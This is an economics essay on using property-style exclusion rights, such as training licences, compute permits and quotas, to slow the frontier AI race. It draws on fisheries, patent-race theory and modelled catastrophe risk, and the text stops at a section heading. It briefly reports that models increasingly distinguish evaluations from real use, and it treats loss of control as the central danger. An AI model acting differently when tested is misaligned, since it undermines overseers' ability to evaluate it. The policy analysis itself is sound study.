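# Exclusion rights and property-style allocation as a remedy for the race in frontier AI development

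## What is the race in frontier AI, and which resource does it use up?

An exclusion right is a legally enforced power to keep others from using or doing something. Examples include land titles, fishing quotas and permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Governments have often created such rights when many parties were overusing something that none of them owned, hoping that people with a limited and secure share would stop rushing to take more. Economists and policy writers now ask whether the same approach would work for the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The options include exclusive licences to train such systems, tradable permits for computing power, caps on research, and controls on who may buy the chips.

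A small number of companies do most of this work. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. States compete too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 64.5 percent of the notable models developed in 2024 were American and 24.2 percent were Chinese, and governments increasingly view AI as economically and strategically important.

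The race is the rivalry among these labs and states to reach each new level of capability first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the harm in its definition: developers or states rush their systems out for advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. It is clearer to define the race separately from the harm, because competition does not automatically cause it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome of competition.

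A racing lab uses up compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research (which makes models stronger) and safety research (which makes them less likely to do harm). All three run on the same chips, so a lab that wants to build stronger models sooner has to move compute to capability research from serving customers or from safety research.

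### The margin that all of them share

Besides the compute that appears in labs' accounts, the race in frontier AI uses up a safety margin, the amount by which people's ability to reliably control AI systems exceeds what those systems can do. The margin is gone once capability overtakes control. Everyone a failure could affect depends on the same margin, whichever lab causes the failure.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this idea mathematically. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Let A be the capability of the leading firm and X a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The margin is X − A. It shrinks at the rate 1 − g while the leader races and grows at the rate g while the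 leader pauses. If g were 0.4, a year of racing would use up 0.6 units of margin, and the leader would have to pause for a year and a half to restore them. There is no danger of disaster while X is at least as high as A. Once A is higher, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger does not fall as the gap widens. Pausing at that point does not end the danger immediately, because existing systems remain beyond the threshold until safety catches up.

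The margin is like a fish stock in that it regrows at its own pace and users can deplete it faster than it regrows. The comparison is flawed because every boat takes fish, whereas in this model only the leading lab draws on the margin, and a lab that is catching up uses none of it until it passes the leader. In Gan's model, by contrast, every lab's research adds its own danger. Anyone designing a quota would have to choose between these models, because the first requires a limit that binds whichever lab is ahead at the time, while the second requires one that binds every lab from the start.

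A lab may run down something its own survival depends on because part of the harm falls on other labs. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chooses it, such as smoke from a factory. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stands to gain. With three equal labs, each keeps the advantage of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Gan calls the neglected part the hazard externality. Internalising it means making the lab bear the full cost of the danger it adds, through a tax, a liability rule, a limit or a property right.

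The labs' losses are only part of the damage. Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fabricated intimate images, so a product's development cost understates its cost to society. Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh include these losses in the firms' calculations. An arrangement could therefore make labs take full account of the losses they impose on one another and still let them develop AI faster than is good for everyone else.

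### A fishery or a lighthouse?

Economists classify resources by whether others can be kept out at a reasonable cost and whether one party's use leaves less for the rest. A sandwich meets both conditions, so it is a private good. An academic journal meets only the first, because the publisher can turn away people who have not paid, but one reader does not use up the article for the next. A lighthouse is the classic public good because it meets neither condition. Its owner cannot hide the beam from ships that have not paid, and no ship dims it for another. Fish in the open sea meet only the second condition, which makes them a common-pool resource. Keeping boats away is hard, and every fish one crew lands is lost to the others.

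The safety margin is a common-pool resource, like a fish stock. It is non-excludable, because no lab can stop a rival from training the next model and no country can keep the effects of a loss of control outside its borders. It is also rivalrous, because a step by one lab leaves all the others less room for error.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) offers a respectable opposing view. It groups AI safety with disease eradication and a low risk of world war, as something that benefits everyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. On this account, the problem is free-riding. A company pays for its own safety work, but the benefits spread to its rivals and the public, so each company does too little and waits for the others.

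Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different things. Protection from a runaway AI system is a public good, because one person's safety takes none away from anyone else. A published method for testing models is also a public good. But protection can be used up, as fish stocks are in a fishery. A stable climate is similar. Blomquist and colleagues list it as a public good, yet each tonne of carbon dioxide uses up part of a limited capacity to absorb it. Paying for more safety research addresses free-riding, while overuse calls for limits on use, such as exclusion rights. Gan's illustrative model suggests that funding alone would not be enough. Forcing every lab to put a quarter of its compute into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to about 4 percent. The inputs come from a hypothetical scenario,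 so the difference between the two policies is more informative than the exact figures.

Blomquist and colleagues also raise a problem with simply rationing capability research. Some safety measures require advanced capabilities, or advance capabilities themselves. Capability research can therefore add to the margin as well as use it up, whereas fishing only depletes the cod stock.

There is also no way to measure the margin, whereas a fisheries agency can estimate a stock in tonnes, though with large errors. Bengio and colleagues report that current evaluations do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A regulator would therefore not know how much margin there was to divide.

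### What a fence can go around

In principle, it is easy to exclude labs from some of the resources the race depends on. Chips are physical objects, and one lab cannot use a chip while another is using it. Data centres have walls to keep people out and meters to measure their electricity use. High costs also help keep the field small. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that the largest training runs will cost more than one billion dollars by 2027 if costs keep growing as they have since 2020.

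Access to model weights, the long lists of numbers that make up a trained model, is harder to control. A company can keep them on its own servers and let customers use the model only through an online service. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, counts such technical controls as instruments of governance on a par with formal rules. But weights are information and can be copied without removing the original, so the company can exclude others only until someone steals or publishes them. A licence to train exists only in law. A state can require one for any training run above a chosen size, much as it does for operating a nuclear reactor, but how well this keeps out unlicensed developers depends on the inspectors.

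Other resources, such as time to prepare, cannot be reserved for one holder. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve from month to month while major laws take years, and a legislature cannot gain extra years for itself while labs elsewhere continue. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Public trust is also shared. One of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects developers to want to avoid an AI counterpart of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public and regulatory backlash, which would be unlikely to affect only the lab that had the accident. Safety from disasters caused by others is shared too, because no lab can secure it for itself, however careful it is.

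A property scheme for AI therefore has to allocate a proxy for the margin, such as chips, training runs, or access to weights. Its designers hope that use of the proxy tracks use of the margin closely enough, but that link can weaken. Several rules set their thresholds by training compute, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now also improve results by using more compute when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not catch.

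### The bundle of rights

In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, Schlager and Ostrom (1992) divide property into five rights, which different people may hold. They worked from fisheries, and the last column of the table below applies their scheme to AI.

| Right | In a fishery | A counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Training models at the frontier at all |
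| Withdrawal | Catching fish | Doing a stated amount of capability research |
| Management | Deciding how, when and where people may fish | Setting the limits on research or compute |
| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | Deciding which companies get a licence |
| Transfer (Schlager and Ostrom's "alienation") | Selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion | Selling the power to set limits or admit newcomers |

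Access and withdrawal are rights to act under existing rules, while the other three give a say over the rules themselves. Salmon and herring fishers in Alaska, for example, may sell their permits freely, as owners can, but a state commission decides how many permits exist and the fishers do not make the rules. Schlager and Ostrom class them only as "authorized users". A lab with a tradable compute permit would be in the same position if a public agency set the total.

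The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, agree among themselves where each crew may set its net, but they have no authority to turn newcomers away. Labs that adopt joint safety standards but have no power over new entrants are in a similar position. In Newfoundland's cod-trap fishery, local fishermen run a lottery for the best places and admit only members of the community, though they cannot sell their right to exclude outsiders. An association of labs that decided who else might train frontier models would hold this stronger kind of right, which would clearly appeal to its members. Schlager and Ostrom found that users who could exclude others often had enough reason to invest for the long term, even when they could not sell their rights.

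They also insist that every right implies a duty on someone else to respect it. Compute is already property. Whether a lab owns its data centres or rents them, other companies have a duty to keep off the chips it has paid for, and courts will enforce that duty. The race continues anyway, just as fishing fleets emptied the sea even though the boats had owners. A lab bears the loss itself when it wastes its chips, but it passes most of the loss to others when it wastes the margin, and stronger property rights in the chips would not change that. No one holds a claim on the margin that would oblige a lab to leave some of it unused.

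The question has become pressing in late 2026. In September the head of Anthropic called for slower development, and several rivals agreed. The White House also reached an accord with six companies, but Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that holds back a release to test it further risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. That is evidence of an incentive to cut testing, but it does not measure how many weeks any lab has cut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points the same way, though its evidence comes from a laboratory game. People chose between safe and unsafe development in a staged AI race, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development.

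## When do exclusion rights end a race, and when do they start one?

Since the 1950s, economists have studied resources that nobody owns, mostly fisheries. Many concluded that the remedy for overuse is to give someone the right to exclude others. Others pointed out that people will also race to acquire that right. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they have different arrangements in mind. Those who favour rights usually assume that a government or an owner divides the resource among existing users, while the critics are thinking of laws that give it to whoever reaches it first.

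### Why an open fishery earns nothing

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus a resource produces over the cost of working it. A farmer with unusually good soil earns rent, but crews on an unusually good fishing ground that is open to anyone end up earning about what they could earn elsewhere.

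An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that a boat costs 10 a day to run and that, when N boats are out, each lands fish worth 20 − N. Five boats land 15 each, or 75 in all, at a cost of 50, which leaves a rent of 25. A sixth boat joins because it would land 14, more than its cost. But the total catch rises only to 84, so the sixth boat adds 9 at a cost of 10. The first five boats would have caught the other 5. Boats keep joining until there are ten, when each lands only enough to cover its cost and no rent is left. Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a prize's value through the resources rivals spend to win it.

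An owner of the ground would stop at five boats, or charge each boat 5 a day, which would make a sixth unprofitable. Weitzman (1974) compared free access with private ownership for many sites of unequal quality. De Meza and Gould (1985), in *Free access vs private ownership*, summarize his result as showing that people overuse sites of average or better quality under free access. They add that poor sites may attract either more or fewer users under free access than under an owner who charges.

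In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), Hardin blamed the overuse of shared resources on free choice in a world of limited capacity, and he recommended coercion. Karpoff (2021) objects that Gordon, Coase, Demsetz and others had already found a better explanation, which is that people use up the surplus competing for it when use rights are not exclusive. On that view, replacing reckless lab directors with careful ones would not be enough, because careful people also overuse what they cannot keep for later.

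Two differences between fish and the safety margin limit how far the argument applies to AI. First, the owner of a fishing ground can charge for each boat, but a charge on labs would have to be based on a proxy for the margin, such as chips. Second, Gordon thought the damage to the fish stock was minor compared with the cost of all the extra boats, as Haddock points out in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, but in AI the lost margin is probably the greater loss. Duplicate data centres are expensive, but losing the safety margin could do harm far more serious than wasted money.

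### Three labs and a shared loss

The same reasoning applies to speed of development. Suppose n labs each choose a speed, and S is the total. Each lab gains g per unit of its own speed. Total speed causes a loss of S²/2, so each added unit does more harm than the last, and the labs share the loss equally. One more unit adds about S to the total loss, but the lab that adds it bears only S/n. Each lab therefore keeps accelerating while g is greater than S/n, and total speed settles at S = ng. If the labs decided together, they would count the whole added loss and stop at S = g, so three labs choosing separately go three times as fast as is best for them as a group.

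If g is 10, three labs acting independently reach a total speed of 30. Their gains are 300 and their loss is 450, so together they are 150 worse off than if they had built nothing. At a total speed of 10, the gains would be 100 and the loss 50, leaving them 50 ahead. With only two labs acting independently, the total speed would be 20 and the gains and loss would both be 200, so the whole surplus would vanish, as it does in the open fishery.

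A lab may stay in a race that loses money because it would lose more by withdrawing alone. Suppose each of the three labs runs at a speed of 10, gains 100 and bears 150 of the loss, for a net loss of 50. If one stops while the others carry on, total speed falls to 20 and the total loss to 200. The lab that stopped still bears a third of that loss, about 67, and has no gains to offset it.

Quotas of g/3 each, or about 3.3, reduce total speed to 10 and leave every lab with a net gain of about 17. The labs would all vote for these quotas, but someone would have to enforce them. Each lab would be tempted to cheat, because at that point one more unit of speed still brings it a benefit of 10 and harms it by only about 3.3. A charge of about 6.7 per unit of speed would also bring the total down to 10, because it equals the part of the harm that each lab would otherwise ignore.

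The example includes only the labs. If the public also lost as much as the labs do, the best total speed would fall to 5, and the quotas that were best for the labs would allow twice that speed.

### Bargains, fences and village rules

Slowing from 30 to 10 would make the three labs 200 better off in total, so why do they not sign a contract to slow down?

The usual starting point for this question is *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which argues that harm is reciprocal. Protecting neighbours from a factory's smoke harms the factory, so the law has to choose which of the two may harm the other, whereas economists had treated the factory as a wrongdoer to restrain. Once the law has chosen, the parties can trade. If the factory holds the right, the neighbours can pay it to stop when clean air is worth more to them than smoke is to the factory, and if the neighbours hold the right,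 the factory can try to buy it from them. Medema (2020), in a history of the idea, gives the theorem that grew out of it, which is that if people are rational and transaction costs are zero, resources end up allocated efficiently, whoever held the rights at the start.

Bargaining costs are not zero for AI. Three labs can negotiate, but they would need to agree on what counts as speed and then check one another's work. The rest of the loss falls on billions of people, and no contract could include them all. Medema adds that bargaining leads to the same efficient outcome, whoever starts with the rights, only under stricter conditions. One is that people's wealth does not limit how strongly they can register what they value. That condition clearly fails here, because a poor country cannot outbid a rich lab for slower development, however much its people have at stake. If the labs began with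 a right to race, the bargain would probably allow more speed than if the public began with a right to safety.

Demsetz (1967) predicted that new property rights should appear when the gains from internalising externalities rise or the costs fall. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *When Do Property Rights Come About?* (2023), he wrote that a main function of property rights is to guide people to internalise externalities, and that an externality persists where a transaction in the rights would cost more than it gained. His evidence came from the Canadian fur trade. Econlib recounts how the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock found that private rights in land among the Indians of Labrador had developed in step with the commercial fur trade, over time and from place to place. As pelts became more valuable, hunters had more reason to take them, overhunting caused greater losses, and it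 became worthwhile for a family to mark out and defend a territory.

Demsetz's theory would predict the interest in licences and permits for AI as the stakes rise. But the theory also takes costs into account, and Parker's (2018) review notes that later economists put more weight on the cost of enforcing a right. An owner can defend the stretch of river where a beaver has its lodge, but the safety margin has no physical location to defend. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* makes the related point that Demsetz took for granted the institutions that rights need before they can emerge. Those institutions exist within one country, but no court could order the United States or China to respect the other's quota.

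Ostrom (1990) doubted that private ownership and state control were the only options for managing a shared resource. The encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the commons* describes her view and gives many examples of communities that use a shared resource without ruining it. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed the evidence since Hardin's essay and also found many groups of users who restrict access and make their own rules. According to Ostrom, long-lived arrangements of this kind tend to have clear membership, rules that the users helped to write, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.

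Frontier labs meet some of these conditions. There are few of them, they can identify one another, and their staff often move between them. But they do their research in secret, so they can't monitor one another as easily as villagers can see whose goats are on the pasture. The labs also differ in money, chips and nationality. Alston, Harris and Mueller, who study how informal claims turn into legal property, conclude that as newcomers differ more in what they bring, informal arrangements may no longer contain the waste, and claimants start lobbying the government for formal title. Penalties that start small and grow work well when a cheat damages one season's grazing, but they are a poor fit for AI development, where the first violation might cause harm that no one can recover from.

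Of the four conditions behind these arguments, the one frontier AI comes closest to meeting is that users be identifiable, at least while training costs keep the field small. The margin has no measurable unit. A country that controls the chips or the data centres can enforce exclusion much more easily inside its borders than outside them. Bargaining among labs is easy enough to be worth trying, but bargaining among everyone they affect is hopeless. The case for rights therefore supports a public authority that sets a limit on a proxy and divides it up. It gives little reason to expect that labs with secure property would slow down without such an authority.

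### When the right goes to whoever arrives first

Many laws apply a first-possession rule, which gives the right to a resource to whoever claims it first instead of dividing it among existing users. Patents work this way, and so do claims on minerals and unsettled land.

Barzel (1968) showed how such a rule affects the timing of inventions, and Haddock applied Barzel's model to farms. In Haddock's example, a group of farmers in the East are considering an empty plot in the West that is big enough for one farm. The labour and equipment for a farm earn 200 a year in the East. In the West, their yearly earnings would rise by 10 each year as the population grows, reaching 200 in year t. The best time to move is therefore year t.

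If the first settler gets the land for good, however, nobody will wait until then. A farmer who arrives a year early gives up 10 and secures all the later surplus. Another farmer would therefore be willing to arrive two years early, and so on. With an interest rate of 10 percent, somebody settles the plot in year t − 10, when it yields only 100. Valued in year t, the losses of the ten early years come to 1,100, the same as the whole of the later surplus. The winner therefore makes no profit, and society loses everything it stood to gain from opening up the land.

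All the waste in this story comes from when the land is settled, because the plot supports one farm under any rule and no one overuses the soil. *Original Assignment of Private Property*, an encyclopedia article, lists *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) and Barzel's work among economic studies that find first appropriation inefficient. The article also distinguishes possession of a stock, such as land with all its future harvests, from possession of a flow, such as a single catch. Giving each fish to whoever catches it leads crews to take too many, while giving the whole fishing ground to the first crew there would lead them to arrive too soon.

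Frontier AI could have both kinds of race. Labs already use up the margin on a first-come basis, with no limit on how much each takes. A law that reserved the frontier for the first lab to reach some milestone would add a race to that milestone.

How much would rivals spend on it? Barzel's farmers lose the entire surplus because they are identical and the earliest always wins. Luck leaves them something. Suppose three labs compete for an exclusive licence worth 90, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, as if every unit of money bought one lottery ticket. If two labs spend 20 each, the third compares its options:

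| The third lab spends | Its chance of winning | Expected prize | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 in 50 | 18 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 in 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 in 70 | 38.6 | 8.6 |

Spending 20 is best for it, and since all three labs face the same choice, each spends 20. Together they spend 60 competing for a prize worth 90. If they had each spent 1, every lab would have had the same one-in-three chance and an expected profit of 29. But each lab would then gain by spending more. Against two rivals spending 1, a lab that spent 11 would hold 11 of the 13 tickets and expect a profit of about 65.

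In general, n identical rivals use up (n − 1)/n of the prize, so if the prize is 90, two would use up 45 and ten would use up 81. Real contestants differ, so they use up less. According to *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, the early models predicted that the entire surplus would be lost because they assumed identical users, while later theory and observation found that some of it survives. A lab with cheaper chips than its rivals could keep part of the prize even in a fierce contest.

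*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models research as a contest. Each firm's spending raises its chance of making an invention at any moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. As in the lottery, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort, but the total now also determines how soon the invention arrives. Loury finds two kinds of waste, even if the winner's reward equals the invention's value to society. Each firm spends more than the firms would choose jointly, and too many firms join.

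Racing at least gets customers the invention sooner, which softens the criticism for most technologies but makes racing more harmful in frontier AI. The three labs in the lottery would waste their 60 if they spent it on lobbyists. Spending it on capability research would also bring dangerous systems forward, and that loss would fall on people who had no chance of winning the lottery.

Evidence from real patents suggests that races are common but far from universal. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), in which researchers summarise their own study, reports that 10 to 11 percent of patents come out of races, rising to 16 percent in computing. Losers were almost three times as likely to abandon their invention. Firms in fields with frequent races filed 53 percent more patents and seemed to patent in smaller steps instead of waiting for bigger milestones. Promising fields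 attract both races and patents, so the races may not have caused all of the extra filing. Still, one would expect firms that fear coming second to patent in smaller steps.

The size of the reward also matters. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a model of repeated patent races to seed industry data and estimated that weaker patents could raise welfare by 46 percent, because firms facing less competition would put off patenting. Nobody has carried out this reform, but the logic is the same as in the farm example, because a smaller surplus gives less reason to come early. Too large a prize can even slow a field down. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that make intermediate breakthroughs and must decide whether to reveal them. Very strong rewards for winning lead firms to keep their findings secret, so others cannot build on them. This would be little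 help to a regulator who wanted slower progress, since nobody outside the lab can prepare for a breakthrough that hasn't been disclosed.

### Could the right come before the race?

If granting rights late causes people to spend early, one answer is to grant the right before anybody has spent much. Barzel suggested that governments could grant or auction the exclusive right to develop a technological opportunity. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, replied that patents already do this, and do it better than an auction would.

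His theory treats an invention as a prospect, a known opportunity that still needs development. A patent applicant has to show something that works, but it need not be useful. A copying process, for example, qualifies even if the copies are illegible. Xerography was patentable in 1937 but reached the market in 1950, and the zip fastener was patentable in 1891 but reached the market in 1923. In the years between, the patent's owner can coordinate the work. Few firms will invest in improving the invention without first reaching an agreement with the owner, so they avoid repeating one another's experiments. The owner can also develop the invention without worrying that a rival will take the results.

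Kitch compared this with mining in the American West, where a prospector who found minerals at the surface could claim the ground without proving that a mine would pay. The right came too late for oil, which had to be found by drilling deep. Courts recognised a claim only after the driller struck oil, so searchers had to spend large sums before they owned anything. Congress solved the problem in 1920 by letting the government lease the exclusive right before drilling began.

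The obvious objection is that people will race for the early grant. McFetridge and Smith made it in *Patents, Prospects, and Economic Surplus* (1980), and Abramowicz's *Patent Auctions* summarizes it as excessive competition in the race to a patent. Kitch's own description of the rules supports the objection. Priority goes to the first to file, and a near miss gets nothing however good the work behind it, so "each searcher must fear that he will be second". If a farmer could secure the Western plot by planting a flag, he would no longer have to farm it at a loss, but farmers would race to plant the flag.

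Awarding exclusive rights at an earlier stage might still help with AI, because it changes what labs do to compete. If an exclusive licence went to the first lab to submit an adequate safety plan, rivals might waste just as much money as in a race to train the strongest model, but writing plans would not use up the safety margin. The benefit would disappear if labs had to develop a dangerous capability to win the licence.

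Other critics worry that the winner would develop the technology too slowly. Abramowicz quotes Merges and Nelson, who had little faith that the holder of a prospect would develop it as energetically as a firm with competitors. This is a serious objection for most inventions, but it is nearly an argument for exclusion rights when a technology's danger comes from speed. The danger of speed also weakens the best defence of patent races. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, argues that rivalry to claim a patent early benefits consumers, because a patent claimed earlier also expires earlier and leaves its owner less time to charge monopoly prices. His argument counts early arrival as a gain to the public, which is in doubt at the AI frontier.

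Two details of Kitch's account make it harder to apply to AI. Mining law required the owner of a claim to do a certain amount of work on it every year or lose it. The rule discouraged people from keeping claims they did not value, but a similar condition on an AI licence would force the holder to keep developing the technology. Kitch also observes that fishing boats are visible, while a firm can explore a technology in secret and leave no trace. The holder of an exclusive right to develop some AI capability could not tell just by watching whether anyone else was developing it.

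An auction avoids the scramble. Haddock describes how the United States has claimed the minerals on its continental shelf and sold the rights as they became worth using. Competing bidders drive the price up to the expected surplus, so nobody profits by starting early. The money goes to the treasury and remains available for other purposes. In the lottery example, selling the licence would save the 60 that the three labs waste.

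An auction requires a seller who can describe what is for sale. Haddock notes that nobody in the 1700s could have auctioned the radio spectrum, because nobody knew it existed. For inventions, he accepts a first-possession rule with a time limit. A shorter right leaves a smaller surplus to race for, but a right of no duration would remove the reason to search. Abramowicz is more open to auctions, and points out that the patent could go to the bidder who accepts the shortest term or promises to charge the lowest price, instead of the one who pays most. But he thinks the patent system is probably better in general, because officials would struggle to decide when to hold the auctions and how to draw the boundaries of inventions that do not yet exist. AI falls between the oil field and the unknown invention. Officials would find it very hard to define a capability that no one has built, but they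 could easily define the right to run a data centre of a given size.

### When does the right arrive, and what does it cover?

These arguments raise two questions about any scheme for AI. The first is when the holder gets the right. Rivals have no reason to race for it if a government assigns it before they have spent much and by a method that doesn't reward speed, such as equal shares or a sale. Expectations matter as much as the formal date. American squatters sometimes obtained title to land after occupying it, according to Haddock, and anyone who noticed had a reason to squat. Labs that expected future permits to be based on past compute use would likewise have a reason to use more compute now.

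A long delay between specifying legal rights and enforcing them is dangerous too. Alston and colleagues found that the longer the delay, the greater the potential for waste, and especially for violence. Violence between labs is unlikely, but a government that announced a limit on training runs three years before it took effect would encourage labs to train as much as possible in the meantime.

Setting a total without dividing it among users brings the race back in another form. Haddock explains that when the number of units is fixed but nobody owns them yet, newcomers spend their resources on claiming units before others do. Fishing crews did this under limits on the season's total catch. If labs could use a national allowance of training compute on a first-come basis, the cap might protect the margin, but labs would rush to use the allowance, which would make careful testing harder.

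The other question is whether the right covers the resource that labs are using up. In the example of three labs with g at 10, suppose that quotas hold two of them to 3.3 each while the third has no quota. The third lab still bears only a third of any added loss, so it accelerates to 23.3, which brings total speed back to 30 and undoes all of the quotas' benefit. It ends up with a net gain of 83, while the two that kept to their quotas each lose 117, compared with 50 in the unrestricted race.

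A real lab would run short of chips or staff well before it could speed up that much, and its gain per unit would shrink as it sped up, so the damage would be smaller than in the model. But the same thing can happen with inputs as with labs, since quotas on chips, for example, leave labs free to make better algorithms. Haddock's condition for avoiding the waste completely is demanding, because one body must control both the rate at which people capture the resource and the technique they use.

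No single body has that control over AI worldwide. Haddock adds in a footnote that if claiming title to a common resource enriches a government, other governments will compete to claim it first, and that governments still settle ownership among themselves by force. Even if a country divided its frontier fairly among its labs, its government would still have a reason to set the total high, for fear that another country was setting a higher one.

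## How much faster do AI labs go because they compete?

A lab in a race has two reasons to go faster than the labs would choose together. It can win market leadership from slower rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The choice of remedy depends partly on which reason matters more. Labs that had to pay for all the danger they add would still compete to arrive first, and a law that settled in advance who would lead the market would not make each lab consider the harm it might do to the others.

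An early formal model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. Each developer chooses only once how much safety to give up for speed, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, so the model cannot show whether developers would slow down if they could watch one another and respond. Several models from 2026 go further, and Gan's quantifies each reason for speed.

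### What a month of delay is worth

Gan follows three labs through a takeoff period, which begins when a model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field.

At full speed, a lab puts half of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The labs need about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about three to cover the second.

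A lab that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent finishes after about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short partly because Gan assumes that a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast, so halving the compute reduces its speed by less than half. The slower lab also has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, and the hazard is the monthly rate at which this happens if it hasn't happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from using an AI system of a given capability, and part comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Both parts rise with capability and fall as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the full-speed rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

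At full speed, the hazard summed over all the months is about 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan places three quarters of that hazard in the second half of the capability scale, so most of the danger falls in the last three months.

Delay therefore gives safety researchers more time to learn before each dangerous level arrives, but it also exposes everyone for longer to the systems that already exist. Gan measures both effects in percent a month, where 1 percent is a change of 0.01 in the cumulative hazard for each extra month of delay. When labs race at full speed, the benefit from extra knowledge is about 10.8 percent a month and the harm from longer exposure is about 2.6 percent. Gan calls the difference, 8.3 percent when calculated from unrounded figures, the value of a month.

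The case for slowing down depends on how quickly safety researchers learn. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to risk, and in Gan's calibration even labs acting together would not slow down.

### The price a lab puts on a month

Suppose the three labs are level and one considers finishing a month later than the others. The delay would lower its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, because money that arrives later is worth less.

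A lab that arrives a month late also loses some of its chance of leading the market. Gan assumes that each lab has a business worth B whoever wins, and that the winner gets a further 3B. With a one-in-three chance of winning, each lab can expect 2B. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5. Arriving a month late therefore lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it about 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of what it expected. Adding the other loss from the delay brings the total to 2.75 percent.

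The lab weighs this against the danger it avoids by waiting. Its research produces a third of the industry's hazard, so if it alone waits, the danger to every lab falls by a third of the value of a month. The other two labs benefit too, but the lab counts only its own benefit. It will wait if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must be at least 8.25 percent. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle.

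For any number of labs N, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. The letter r stands for the monthly discount rate and κ for how strongly an early arrival improves the odds. The prize's share of everything the labs stand to own at the end is π, here one half. The formula separates the reasons for speed:

| Reason for speed | Formula | Size with three labs, percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money sooner | r | 0.25 |
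| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

A common rule sets one limit that binds every competitor. If all three labs finish a month later, their relative positions stay the same and one of them still wins the prize. The whole hazard falls at once, and the only cost is that everybody earns a month later. Labs choosing together would therefore wait whenever a month is worth more than 0.25 percent, while labs choosing separately would wait only if it were worth 33 times as much.

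### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan then calculates where the labs end up under different arrangements. Safety research takes 5 percent of compute in every row.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research (percent) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three labs, with the prize no longer depending on speed | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
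| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Two labs race | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Four or five labs race | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

The common rule would come close to stopping capability research. The labs in the model still finish after 69 months because their compute doubles every six months regardless of how they use it. By then they own almost 3,000 times as much as at the start. Investors might not pay for that much hardware while capability barely moved, but Gan treats the growth of compute as given, so the model leaves out this possibility.

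The row with the 12-month limit is probably the better guide to policy, because a government that feared a foreign rival might accept a year's delay but would be unlikely to accept four. A year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 under the unlimited rule.

Safety measures that don't limit speed reduce risk less than they appear to, because the labs respond by going faster. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But delay is less valuable when each month is safer, so the racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent.

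### Is it the contest or the hazard?
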